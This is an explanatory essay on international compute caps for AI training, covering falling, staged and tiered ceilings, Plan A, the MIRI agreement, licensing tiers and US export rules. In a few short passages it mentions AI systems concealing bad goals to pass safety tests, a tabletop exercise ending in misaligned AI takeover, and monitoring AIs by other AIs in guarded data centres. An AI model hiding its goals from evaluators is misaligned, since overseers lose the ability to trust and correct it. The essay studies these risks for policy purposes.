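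Barnett also suggests that a tight cap could push researchers towards methods that suit small training runs, and those improvements would require lowering the cap again. But there is evidence that many past gains were larger in large runs, and a low cap would put such gains out of reach. Nobody has yet imposed a cap like this, so nobody has directly measured which effect would be stronger.

*The Closing Window* warns that research restrictions, which apply to people, become far less effective if AI systems can do the research. An agreement would then have to control what existing models do, which is harder than controlling training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

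### How low a cap can go

Inspectors can enforce a cap only if they can find the computers that could be used to break it. The MIRI agreement requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, while smaller groups can stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster depends on the cap. Sixteen H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is a long time to hide a training run, and the model would be out of date before training finished. But if regulators lower the cap to 10²² operations, the same chips can break it in a little over a week.

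Keeping the two-year margin would require shrinking the permitted cluster a hundredfold too, to 0.16 of an H100. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so that is roughly one ordinary computer. Under the formula, the cap would fall to this level after 4.2 years of threefold annual gains or 2.6 years of sixfold annual gains.

The practical floor of a falling cap is the level of consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these, and think it would be morally wrong to try. Enforcement is likely to fail well before the cap falls that far. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI says that even its own limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

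Once a falling cap reaches the lowest level that regulators can enforce, it becomes a fixed cap. Algorithms continue to improve, so the capability of the permitted models starts to rise. By then, anyone with a good computer can train models up to the cap.

A higher starting point delays this. A cap that starts at 10²⁷ takes about 10.5 years to reach 10²² if it falls threefold a year, or 6.4 years if it falls sixfold. But it also permits models a thousand times larger at the beginning, and holds capability at that higher level throughout.

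How dangerous the floor would be depends on what a small computer could eventually train. *The Closing Window* describes the end point as the stage when a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controlling AI through compute would probably be infeasible. As a rough calculation, suppose that matching Claude Fable 5.0 takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, as Nesov estimates, and that a consumer machine has a fifth of the power of an H100. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, that machine could complete the training in a one-year run about nine years from now. If they cut it to a sixth each year, that would be possible in about five and a half years. This ignores memory, which a consumer machine would run out of, and assumes that better methods help small computers as much as large ones, so the true date could be a good deal later.

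Distributed training could bring the floor closer. If developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, each cluster can be legal while the whole run is far above the cap. The agreement already tries to prevent this by treating chips linked by fast connections as one cluster, and by limiting the memory and speed of unmonitored clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests making the permitted clusters smaller if those limits prove too loose, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Each of these is more intrusive than counting chips in a data centre, and a competent opponent could evade at least some of them.

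*The Closing Window* also rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government can try to buy back chips it has sold, but it can't make people forget a published method. This favours acting early, and restricting research rather than relying on later cuts to the cap.

### The chips that pile up

Under a falling cap on training, companies can still buy chips to run existing models for their customers, so their stock of chips can keep growing while the largest training run they are allowed shrinks. If someone then abandons the cap, or it expires, all those chips could become available for training at once. A participant in the 2023 debate under *AI pause will likely backfire* made the general point that a temporary slowdown may delay powerful AI, but progress can then partly catch up with the old trend, which shortens the critical period just before powerful AI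 arrives.

Falling caps make the jump larger. Suppose a developer starts with just enough chips to train at the cap, and its stock then grows fourfold a year. After three years, it could train with 64 times the permitted compute if the cap had stayed fixed, or about 1,700 times if the cap had fallen threefold a year.

The extra factor of 27 comes entirely from the lower cap. The developer has the same chips and methods in both cases, so a break-out would produce the same model. But under the falling cap, everyone else has weaker models to compare that model with and less experience of models of intermediate capability, which may well matter for safety.

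The MIRI agreement includes several ways to address growth in the stock of AI chips. The most direct is that its governing council may limit the number made each year, so that manufacturers replace old chips and add only a modest number. Chips typically last a few years, so the stock would level off under such a limit. However, the limit is optional, and the council can adopt it only if the United States and China agree.

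The agreement also lets inspectors make the existing stock of chips less useful for training. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors can therefore require slow cables, which let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model. If they can't verify what a data centre is doing, it has to switch its chips off. Since the chips are in known places, other countries can watch them and disable them in an emergency. A government that broke the agreement would have to replace the cables, and other countries could see it doing so.

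A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or let inspectors make them permanently unusable. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence seems unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that the draft does not include, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

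The most drastic response is for governments to dismantle all existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues considered this but rejected it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

All these measures apply to chips that inspectors know about. *The Closing Window* warns that governments which expect a prohibition may stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored computing power after it takes effect. Announcing a cap years in advance could therefore enlarge the hidden stock. Limits on future production wouldn't affect the stockpiled chips, although those chips would wear out like any others.

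An orderly end to the cap has the same problem. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had, among other things, a track record of solving safety problems over several years and broad agreement that their methods work. If governments then removed the cap in one step, developers could legally use the whole accumulated stock in their next training runs. Raising the cap gradually would give researchers a chance to study each larger model before anyone trained the next.

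## Ceilings that rise in agreed steps

Governments that expect to raise a cap eventually can plan the increases in advance. A *staged ceiling* starts low and rises in steps, each on a set date or once developers have met a safety condition. A falling cap only decreases, unless someone decides otherwise. A government can use both at once if the falling limit applies to compute and the rising one to capability.

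### Rising in capability, falling in compute

Suppose regulators want the capability ceiling, measured in effective compute, to rise by a factor of g each year, while algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r. The compute cap must then follow

C(t) = C₀ × (g / r)ᵗ

If g is 1, the capability ceiling stays constant and the compute cap falls, as in the previous section. If g equals r, the compute cap stays fixed. A fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore also a capability ceiling that rises three- or sixfold a year, although nobody chose that rate. If g is between 1 and r, the compute cap falls while the capability ceiling rises.

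| Intended yearly rise in the capability ceiling | Compute cap if efficiency grows 1.5× a year | If it grows 3× | If it grows 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls by a third | Falls by two thirds | Falls by five sixths |
| 1.5× | Stays the same | Halves | Falls by three quarters |
| 3× | Doubles | Stays the same | Halves |
| 6× | Quadruples | Doubles | Stays the same |

When a treaty raises the capability ceiling in agreed steps, regulators have to adjust the compute cap for gains in efficiency. Suppose the treaty allows a tenfold step in capability after two years. If efficiency triples each year, better methods alone raise capability ninefold, so regulators need to raise the cap by only 11 per cent. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, methods alone raise capability 36-fold, and regulators have to cut the cap to 28 per cent of its old level to keep the step to tenfold.

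A treaty therefore has to specify whether its ceiling limits compute or capability. Inspectors can count compute, but a capability ceiling requires tests of finished models or an indirect measure such as pretraining loss, which OpenAI has proposed.

### Plan A's schedule

The most detailed staged ceiling so far is Plan A, the international slowdown that backslashN worried about. It comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is the group's alternative. Its main policies are recommendations to governments, and most of the events that follow are forecasts of those policies' effects.

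| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China sign the deal, and AI development stops for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise the capability ceiling at the same rate and at the same time |
| Mid-2030s | They stop near the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence, after researchers have solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) |

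Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced their scenario in July, write that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The deal may start too late. In an 80,000 Hours interview that same month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it.

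The authors expect the stop in the mid-2030s to bring most of the benefit for a tolerable risk. AI systems at that level could do most office work and, in the scenario, make the economy roughly double each year. The authors think people could still control these systems, even if some had bad goals, by keeping them in guarded data centres and having other AI systems watch them. Nobody could rely on such measures against a superintelligence.

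The two governments can raise the ceiling together only if they agree on what the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls a "capabilities schedule". They decide which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth accepting. They also decide which algorithms to ban and which lines of research improve safety enough to justify the capability they add. Each country then regulates its own companies, in full view of the others.

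In the scenario, one such decision causes a dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators object because they judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and this model could gain new abilities afterwards. After threats and shouting between the two presidents, both countries ban the technique. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which quotes the episode, criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling such disputes.

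### Raising the ceiling with chips or with algorithms

Plan A restricts algorithmic progress and gets most of its added capability from compute, which is the reverse of a compute cap. In the table's terms, governments push r down towards 1 so that compute can rise almost as fast as the capability ceiling. The world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, when it is about 100 times its 2030 level. It grows more slowly after that, and by 2040 it is about 10,000 times its 2030 level.

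Kokotajlo's main argument for this is that governments can undo a build-up of chips, but not the spread of an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones are. Plentiful compute would also make safety methods that need a lot of it practical. If a safer design needs ten times as much compute, developers whose supply is growing quickly can use it after a year or two.

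Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that all these chips would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. He fears an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own successors faster and faster. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also use every published algorithm that regulators had banned. Plan A protects against this with a mutual threat to destroy data centres, but Davidson doubts governments would carry it out.

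Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If that proved unsafe, they could still switch to adding chips, but a country that had built thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to dismantle them. Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative", and Davidson isn't sure which version is safer.

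If the stock of chips were frozen, though, the ceiling would rise as fast as researchers found better methods. Barnett's study of past improvements suggests that a shortage of compute would not slow such improvements much. To raise the ceiling in agreed steps, governments would still have to control which algorithms developers use, without the spare compute that safer but less efficient designs need.

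### Why Plan A lets followers catch up

Under a fixed ceiling, a leader can stay ahead by keeping its methods secret. Plan A removes most of that advantage by requiring companies to publish nearly all their research, including code, experiments and training runs. The parameters of finished models and much of the training data stay locked in the data centres. The slower pace also gives followers time to use what they read, and Plan A predicts that dozens of companies will reach the frontier.

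Followers would not catch up completely. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates, very roughly, that only 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would spread under full publication, because some of it consists of large datasets that don't leak easily. The estimate is 47 per cent if researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary and release redacted reports, and 14 per cent if nobody inside can leave or communicate with the outside.

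Followers gain chips as well. According to figures Davidson takes from Plan A, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI compute before the deal, China has 8 per cent and everyone else has 12 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent. The American advantage over China shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold, which is one reason Plan A gives for thinking China would sign.

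Letting followers catch up is mainly meant to prevent a few people from gaining extreme power. A company or government with by far the best AI could use it to manipulate elections or, eventually, to seize control. If many companies in many countries offered similar systems, customers could leave a company whose AI served its owner's interests, and citizens could consult a foreign model if their own government's models produced propaganda. Kokotajlo thinks a follower six months behind would be in serious danger during an intelligence explosion, but not at the slower pace of Plan A.

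The authors also expect publication to weaken the race. Many of today's models reason in readable text, which helps people notice bad behaviour. A company might gain an advantage by replacing the text with something more efficient that nobody can read. Under Plan A, its competitors would see the new method immediately and could copy it, so the company would have little reason to give up the safety benefit. This argument probably understates the value of being first, since even a few months' lead can win customers.

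Leading companies stand to lose the most from full publication, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* predicts that they and much of the US executive branch will oppose it. Kokotajlo guesses that full publication is the part of Plan A least likely to happen.

### The dangers of waiting

Governments could leave the ceiling where it was if their only aim were to avoid dangerous AI. The authors call this Plan S, a full shutdown, and the MIRI agreement is similar. They prefer to keep raising the ceiling because they think waiting has dangers of its own. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains three of these dangers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

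The largest risk is that the deal falls apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. One of Plan A's authors puts the risk that an AI slowdown deal collapses or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40 per cent, with a wide margin of error. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach about 60 per cent over ten years, and Plan A takes eleven. The author thinks better AI might help stabilise the deal, which would lower the risk in later years.

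If the deal failed after three years of Plan A, the rising ceiling would have let researchers use better AI systems for safety work than the models they started with, which are all they would have had during a three-year shutdown. But they would also face a much larger stock of chips, for the reason Davidson gives.

Alexander next considers the danger of hidden chips. The authors estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. They assume that a rival hides the other 1.5 per cent and trains the most dangerous AI it can, and calculate that the rival would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

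If the world's total number of chips grew a hundredfold by 2033 and nobody added to the hidden chips, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015 per cent. That would make it easier for the legal projects to stay ahead, but it wouldn't slow the hidden project, which could also read all the published research. Kokotajlo would have governments adjust the speed of the legal projects so that they keep their lead without giving the hidden project too many new ideas.

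The third danger, which also limits falling caps, is that chips and algorithms will improve until dangerous training can run on machines that inspectors can't find. Alexander thinks that governments could slow this cheaply, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

He adds that the main scenario leaves out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that could happen during a delay and that advanced AI might help prevent. As alignment research reduces the danger from AI, further delay will eventually add more risk than it removes, though he thinks that is decades away.

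### Steps set by date and steps set by condition

The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. Scher and colleagues set no length for their halt and would lift it only on evidence of safety. Plan A includes specific years, but its authors chose them to make the story concrete, and its later steps depend on what developers can show to be safe.

The argument for tying each increase to conditions rather than a timetable is that nobody knows in advance how long safety research will take. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the AI they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. A timetable gives them enough time only if whoever wrote it correctly guessed how long the research would take.

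Plan A's last step shows the difference. In the scenario, countries hold AI at top-human level from the mid-2030s while huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment, and this work succeeds by about 2040. Suppose it has not succeeded by then.

If the treaty raises the ceiling in 2040 whether or not alignment is solved, companies may then build superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe, using 10,000 times the compute that existed in 2030. If the increase depends on solving alignment, the ceiling stays where it is until that happens. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if necessary.

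Waiting would be harder in practice. By 2045, a hidden project begun in 2030 would have run for fifteen years, longer than the decade the authors consider fairly safe. The deal could also collapse during the extra five years. Alexander is willing to wait until 2100, but he assumes that trustworthy AI systems will already be helping to keep the peace by then, and nobody has such systems in this example.

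Regulators would also have to judge whether the conditions for each step had been met. They would base their approval on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI system with bad goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. Such a system could pass every test, so regulators would think the condition was met when it wasn't.

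A date is much harder to misjudge or manipulate. With a date, a government also knows when it will regain its freedom, which probably makes signing easier, but companies would have a strong incentive to stockpile chips for that day.

A treaty could require both, so that the ceiling would rise no earlier than 2040, and then only if the members agreed that the safety condition was met. The date would prevent a rise in 2036 based on a persuasive but mistaken safety case, and the condition would prevent one in 2040 if safety problems were still unsolved. The treaty's default for disagreements would also matter, because any member could block a step if the ceiling stayed put by default, or force one if it rose by default.

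### Pressure to approve the next step

Many critics doubt that governments would hold such a ceiling in place when a step turned out to be unsafe. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he says that "humans are unlikely to listen rather than push through".

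A ceiling that is meant to rise makes this more likely. Companies invest expecting the next step, and regulators who refuse it must explain why the plan has stalled. The plan also requires many approvals, and each one adds to the risk of error. If regulators had a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake at each of five steps, the total risk would be about 14 per cent. Kokotajlo himself estimates the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

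The authors largely accept that this could happen. They think the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they mistakenly believe is safe, probably in the early years, when regulators have the least experience.

In the interview, Kokotajlo also describes how it might happen later. A new American president is enthusiastic about AI, and researchers have made some real progress on alignment. American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries doubt the safety case, but not enough to destroy the data centres and wreck the world economy. The United States goes ahead, and the safety case may turn out to be wrong.

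He answers that this is still much better than the present course. The world would have had several years to study the problem, and outside experts could read and criticise the safety case because the research would be public. Under the alternatives that also lead to superintelligence, he thinks regulators would have less information or not exist at all, leaving companies to judge themselves. He tells people who are most afraid of regulators' mistakes to support a full shutdown.

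The authors have also tested the plan in about ten tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. These went much better on average than their exercises without a deal, but some still ended badly. In one, the players severely restricted compute without making research public. Few people could work with the models, and those who could had learned little about alignment after several years. A new administration then removed the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

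This supports the authors' view that a ceiling can be too strict to last, because the ceiling that gave way had produced little progress to justify it. But ten games, run by the people who wrote the plan, can't show how likely that is. The games also show that a new government can abandon the limits, as critics of a rising ceiling fear.

The choice between Plan A and a shutdown depends heavily on how long an agreement can last. Kokotajlo says he might well favour something close to a shutdown if he were convinced that countries could keep a stable deal for decades. Soares thinks an attempt at Plan A could lead to a shutdown if it produced warning signs clear enough to persuade world leaders to stop.

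## Tiered caps: different limits for different runs, countries and developers

Under Plan A, the United States and China raise a single cap together, whereas a *tiered cap* sets several limits at once. Governments can set tiers by the size of a training run, in which case the same limits apply to leaders and followers. They can also allow some countries more computing power than others, or cap only some developers. Tiers of this kind can treat leaders and followers differently, and so make followers catch up sooner, later or not at all.

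### Free, licensed and prohibited runs

Both proposals for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP sort runs by size. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The other proposal is in *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) Koopmanschap and Barten list both plans' limits on run size and speed. The chip counts below assume that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

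| | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training is free | Up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training needs a licence or registration | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training is prohibited | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Oversight of speed begins | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |
| Higher speeds are prohibited | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |

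The middle band works differently in the two plans. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works, describes three licences. A developer needs a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and must submit a plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut the system down. A data centre or cloud provider needs a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and must track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone who builds on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically if the changes don't make the model significantly more capable. Some activities are illegal at any size, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems.

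In Aguirre's plan, a developer whose run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP only has to register the run and report its compute. Whether the developer also needs approval depends on what the system can do. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* rate each system on autonomy (acting over many steps without supervision), generality (a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (expert-level performance at its best tasks).

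| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
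| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, so it would be in RT-1. The leading models of late 2026 work for long periods on their own and match experts at many tasks, which presumably puts them in RT-3. Their developers would need government approval before training, even for runs far below the cap.

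Aguirre's speed limits apply only to running a model. Training is limited only by total compute, so a developer could use any number of chips as long as it stopped at 10²⁷ FLOP. The finished system could use no more than 10²⁰ operations a second to compute its outputs. Aguirre thinks the two limits together could probably prevent runaway superintelligence, but concedes that they would not rule out AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

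Tiers by size do little to stop followers from catching up, because every developer is still allowed to go up to 10²⁷, as under a single fixed ceiling. Licensing could slow small companies that struggle to write a safety case, and some might stay just under 10²⁵ to avoid it. That would create a second group of developers, a hundredfold below those at the ceiling.

Better algorithms then make the unlicensed tier more capable. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP will match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2.6 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or in 4.2 years if it triples each year. Anyone could then train models as capable as those both plans now prohibit, without a licence. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* makes the same objection to any licensing threshold, and argues that licensing gains "at most" a few years before there are too many capable developers to police. Aguirre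 expects the limits may have to fall, and would let an international agency lower them.

### Counting the leader's compute in the follower's model

A follower can save a lot of compute by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If regulators count only the compute a follower uses in its own run, it might gain much of a 10²⁶ FLOP model's ability while staying in the free tier.

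Aguirre's accounting rules close this route, at least on paper. The total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its data, so in this example it would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Likewise, a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model has to count the compute that went into the original. Discarded trial models don't count toward the total.

This affects followers far more than leaders, because followers have more to gain from copying. It's also difficult to check, because a follower could collect a rival's outputs through ordinary customer accounts and leave them out of its records. An inspector who counts only chips and hours would not notice. *A Narrow Path*'s application licence would cover open modification of a licensed model, but a new model trained secretly on that model's outputs is harder to detect.

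### Country tiers and the AI Diffusion Framework

The nearest thing to country tiers in law was a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It limited exports of advanced AI chips and divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
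| Most other countries, such as India, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | The equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, and more for companies with special approval |
| China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Licences refused by default |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards a country's allowance. Approved cloud companies could exceed the allowance when building data centres in middle-group countries, but had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the first group and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the strongest closed models, those above a threshold that would rise as open-weight models improved.

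The allowance limited a country's chips but only weakly limited its training. At full speed, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks and more than 10²⁷ in a year. A middle-group country that put its whole allowance into one project could therefore have trained at the level of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It would not have had enough spare chips to experiment on the same scale or serve many customers, and this might have held it back more than the size of its largest run.

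The groups also reflected how much Washington trusted each country, not how far behind its developers were. France and South Korea were both in the first group, though they have AI companies trying to catch up with the American leaders. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could build frontier models within a few years by pooling computing capacity from Europe and elsewhere. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. It predicts that keeping up with a moving frontier would take much more investment. A fixed ceiling on training compute would remove much of that cost, because the leaders' runs would stop growing.

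Denying China chips works like a lower cap and probably slows its efforts to catch up. But this works only as long as China can't make or smuggle in enough chips, and it doesn't stop improvements in algorithms.

The middle-group limits never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the requirements would stifle American innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries the rule had put in a second tier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that the United States still had to choose between promoting its AI infrastructure abroad while keeping an edge at the frontier, and continuing mainly to protect that edge while other countries narrowed the gap.

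The administration turned to separate deals. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both in the middle group under the old rule, could become models for others. The idea of a favoured group has also survived. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Neither approach caps the leaders, so neither gives followers a fixed target to converge on.

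### Rules for frontier developers only

Regulators could instead decide which companies to bind based on their total spending on AI research or compute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a model is a poor target for regulation because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on the computing power used to run them. Rules based on a model's training compute may also go out of date quickly. A company's total spending is harder to split up or disguise.

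According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Anthropic has proposed a framework that would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would cover a rich newcomer with no revenue yet. Covered developers would have to undergo outside evaluation and report regularly, and courts could pause their future releases. The framework doesn't cap compute, but a cap for leaders only would need a similar test to determine which developers it covers.

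Such a test can miss a follower that spends little. By MIRI's cost estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million. A company could pay for that run and have most of a billion dollars left for experiments and salaries without meeting either condition. As algorithms improve, the same budget will buy a stronger model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the figures. An appendix discusses how to scope pacing that applies only to frontier companies. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 per cent with it. If only the leader had to make that change, a follower with 30 per cent of the leader's compute could use about as much for capabilities research as the leader does.

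### Leaders only, everyone, or followers lower

Suppose again that the leader's runs use 10²⁶ FLOP and the nearer follower's use 10²⁵, and that the follower wants to increase the compute per run fourfold a year. A cap keeps the leader at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Who is capped | Follower's run after 1.7 years | Follower's run after 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| The leader only, at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Everyone, at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
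| The leader at 10²⁶ and the follower at 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

In the first two cases, the follower catches up with the leader on the same day, but only the follower under a leaders-only cap then keeps scaling up. It soon trains with ten times the leader's compute. That cap therefore changes who leads but doesn't keep anyone below 10²⁶.

A leaders-only cap would probably also help the follower catch up sooner. Investors, customers and researchers would have a reason to move to the company that is still allowed to grow, and the follower could hope to take first place instead of sharing it. If the extra money let the follower grow its compute sixfold a year instead of fourfold, it would catch up after about 1.3 years. Capping each follower once it reaches the leader's level would prevent overtaking, but the rule would then work like a uniform cap.

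A leaders-only cap makes more sense as a first step. Aguirre would have the United States first ask companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Meanwhile, the government would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. Followers are mostly well below 10²⁷, so at first the cap would affect only the leaders. The time followers need to reach the cap gives negotiators some time to work, though less if rivals speed up because the leaders have stopped.

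A lower cap for followers does delay them. A follower held at a tenth of the leader's cap can match the leader's present effective compute only when its methods have become ten times as efficient, which takes about 15 months at sixfold annual gains and 25 months at threefold. The leader's methods improve over the same period too, so it matters which caps stay fixed:

| Leader's cap | Follower's cap | Follower reaches the leader's present level | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
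|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed at a tenth | After 15 to 25 months | Stays tenfold |
| Fixed | Starts at a tenth and falls as efficiency improves | Never | Grows three- to sixfold a year |
| Falls as efficiency improves | Falls too, always at a tenth | Never | Stays tenfold |

The table assumes that both developers use the same methods. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, its advantage is larger in every row.

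Two fixed caps are enough if governments want the leader to stay ahead, since the follower is always 15 to 25 months behind. But if governments think today's leading models are too dangerous for many developers to have, the caps only delay the spread of such models. The follower's cap then has to fall even if the leader's doesn't, with all the difficulties of any falling cap.

A tenfold gap is also wider than the current one, since the best open-weight model is behind the best public model by a factor of only about two in effective compute. A developer in that position would have to train its next model with a fifth of the compute it has already used. Better methods would bring it back to its present level after 11 to 18 months. Until then, its old model would serve customers better, and if that model's parameters are public, nobody can withdraw them.

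Enforcement is also hardest at the lower cap. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at full speed completes 10²⁵ operations in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site of that size usually has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so it is hard to recognise from the air. The 10,000-chip sites needed to reach the leader's limit in the same time are recognisable in satellite images. Inspectors would therefore have to find the smaller sites in the places where developers have the most to gain by hiding them and may well think the arrangement unfair.

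### One project above the cap

Miotti's 2023 paper, *Taking control*, would allow only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to train models above its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), describes a single laboratory cut off from the internet, possibly in Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate teams, pass strict background checks, face prison for leaking secrets and agree not to join similar projects afterwards. Any country could join the moratorium and share in the benefits, starting with discoveries in fields such as medicine, but access to the most advanced research would be much more limited.

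For companies, this is a uniform cap, and they would still bunch together beneath it. The consortium would be ahead of them, and no company would be allowed to try to catch up. Its lead would shrink, though, if the cap stayed fixed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a similar plan by Tolga Bilge, in which only a joint laboratory may train above 10²³ FLOP, and its own limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 250 times higher. If efficiency grew three- to sixfold a year, companies that stayed under their own cap would match what the laboratory's limit allows today in three to five years. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the threshold for everyone outside the consortium has to come down over time.

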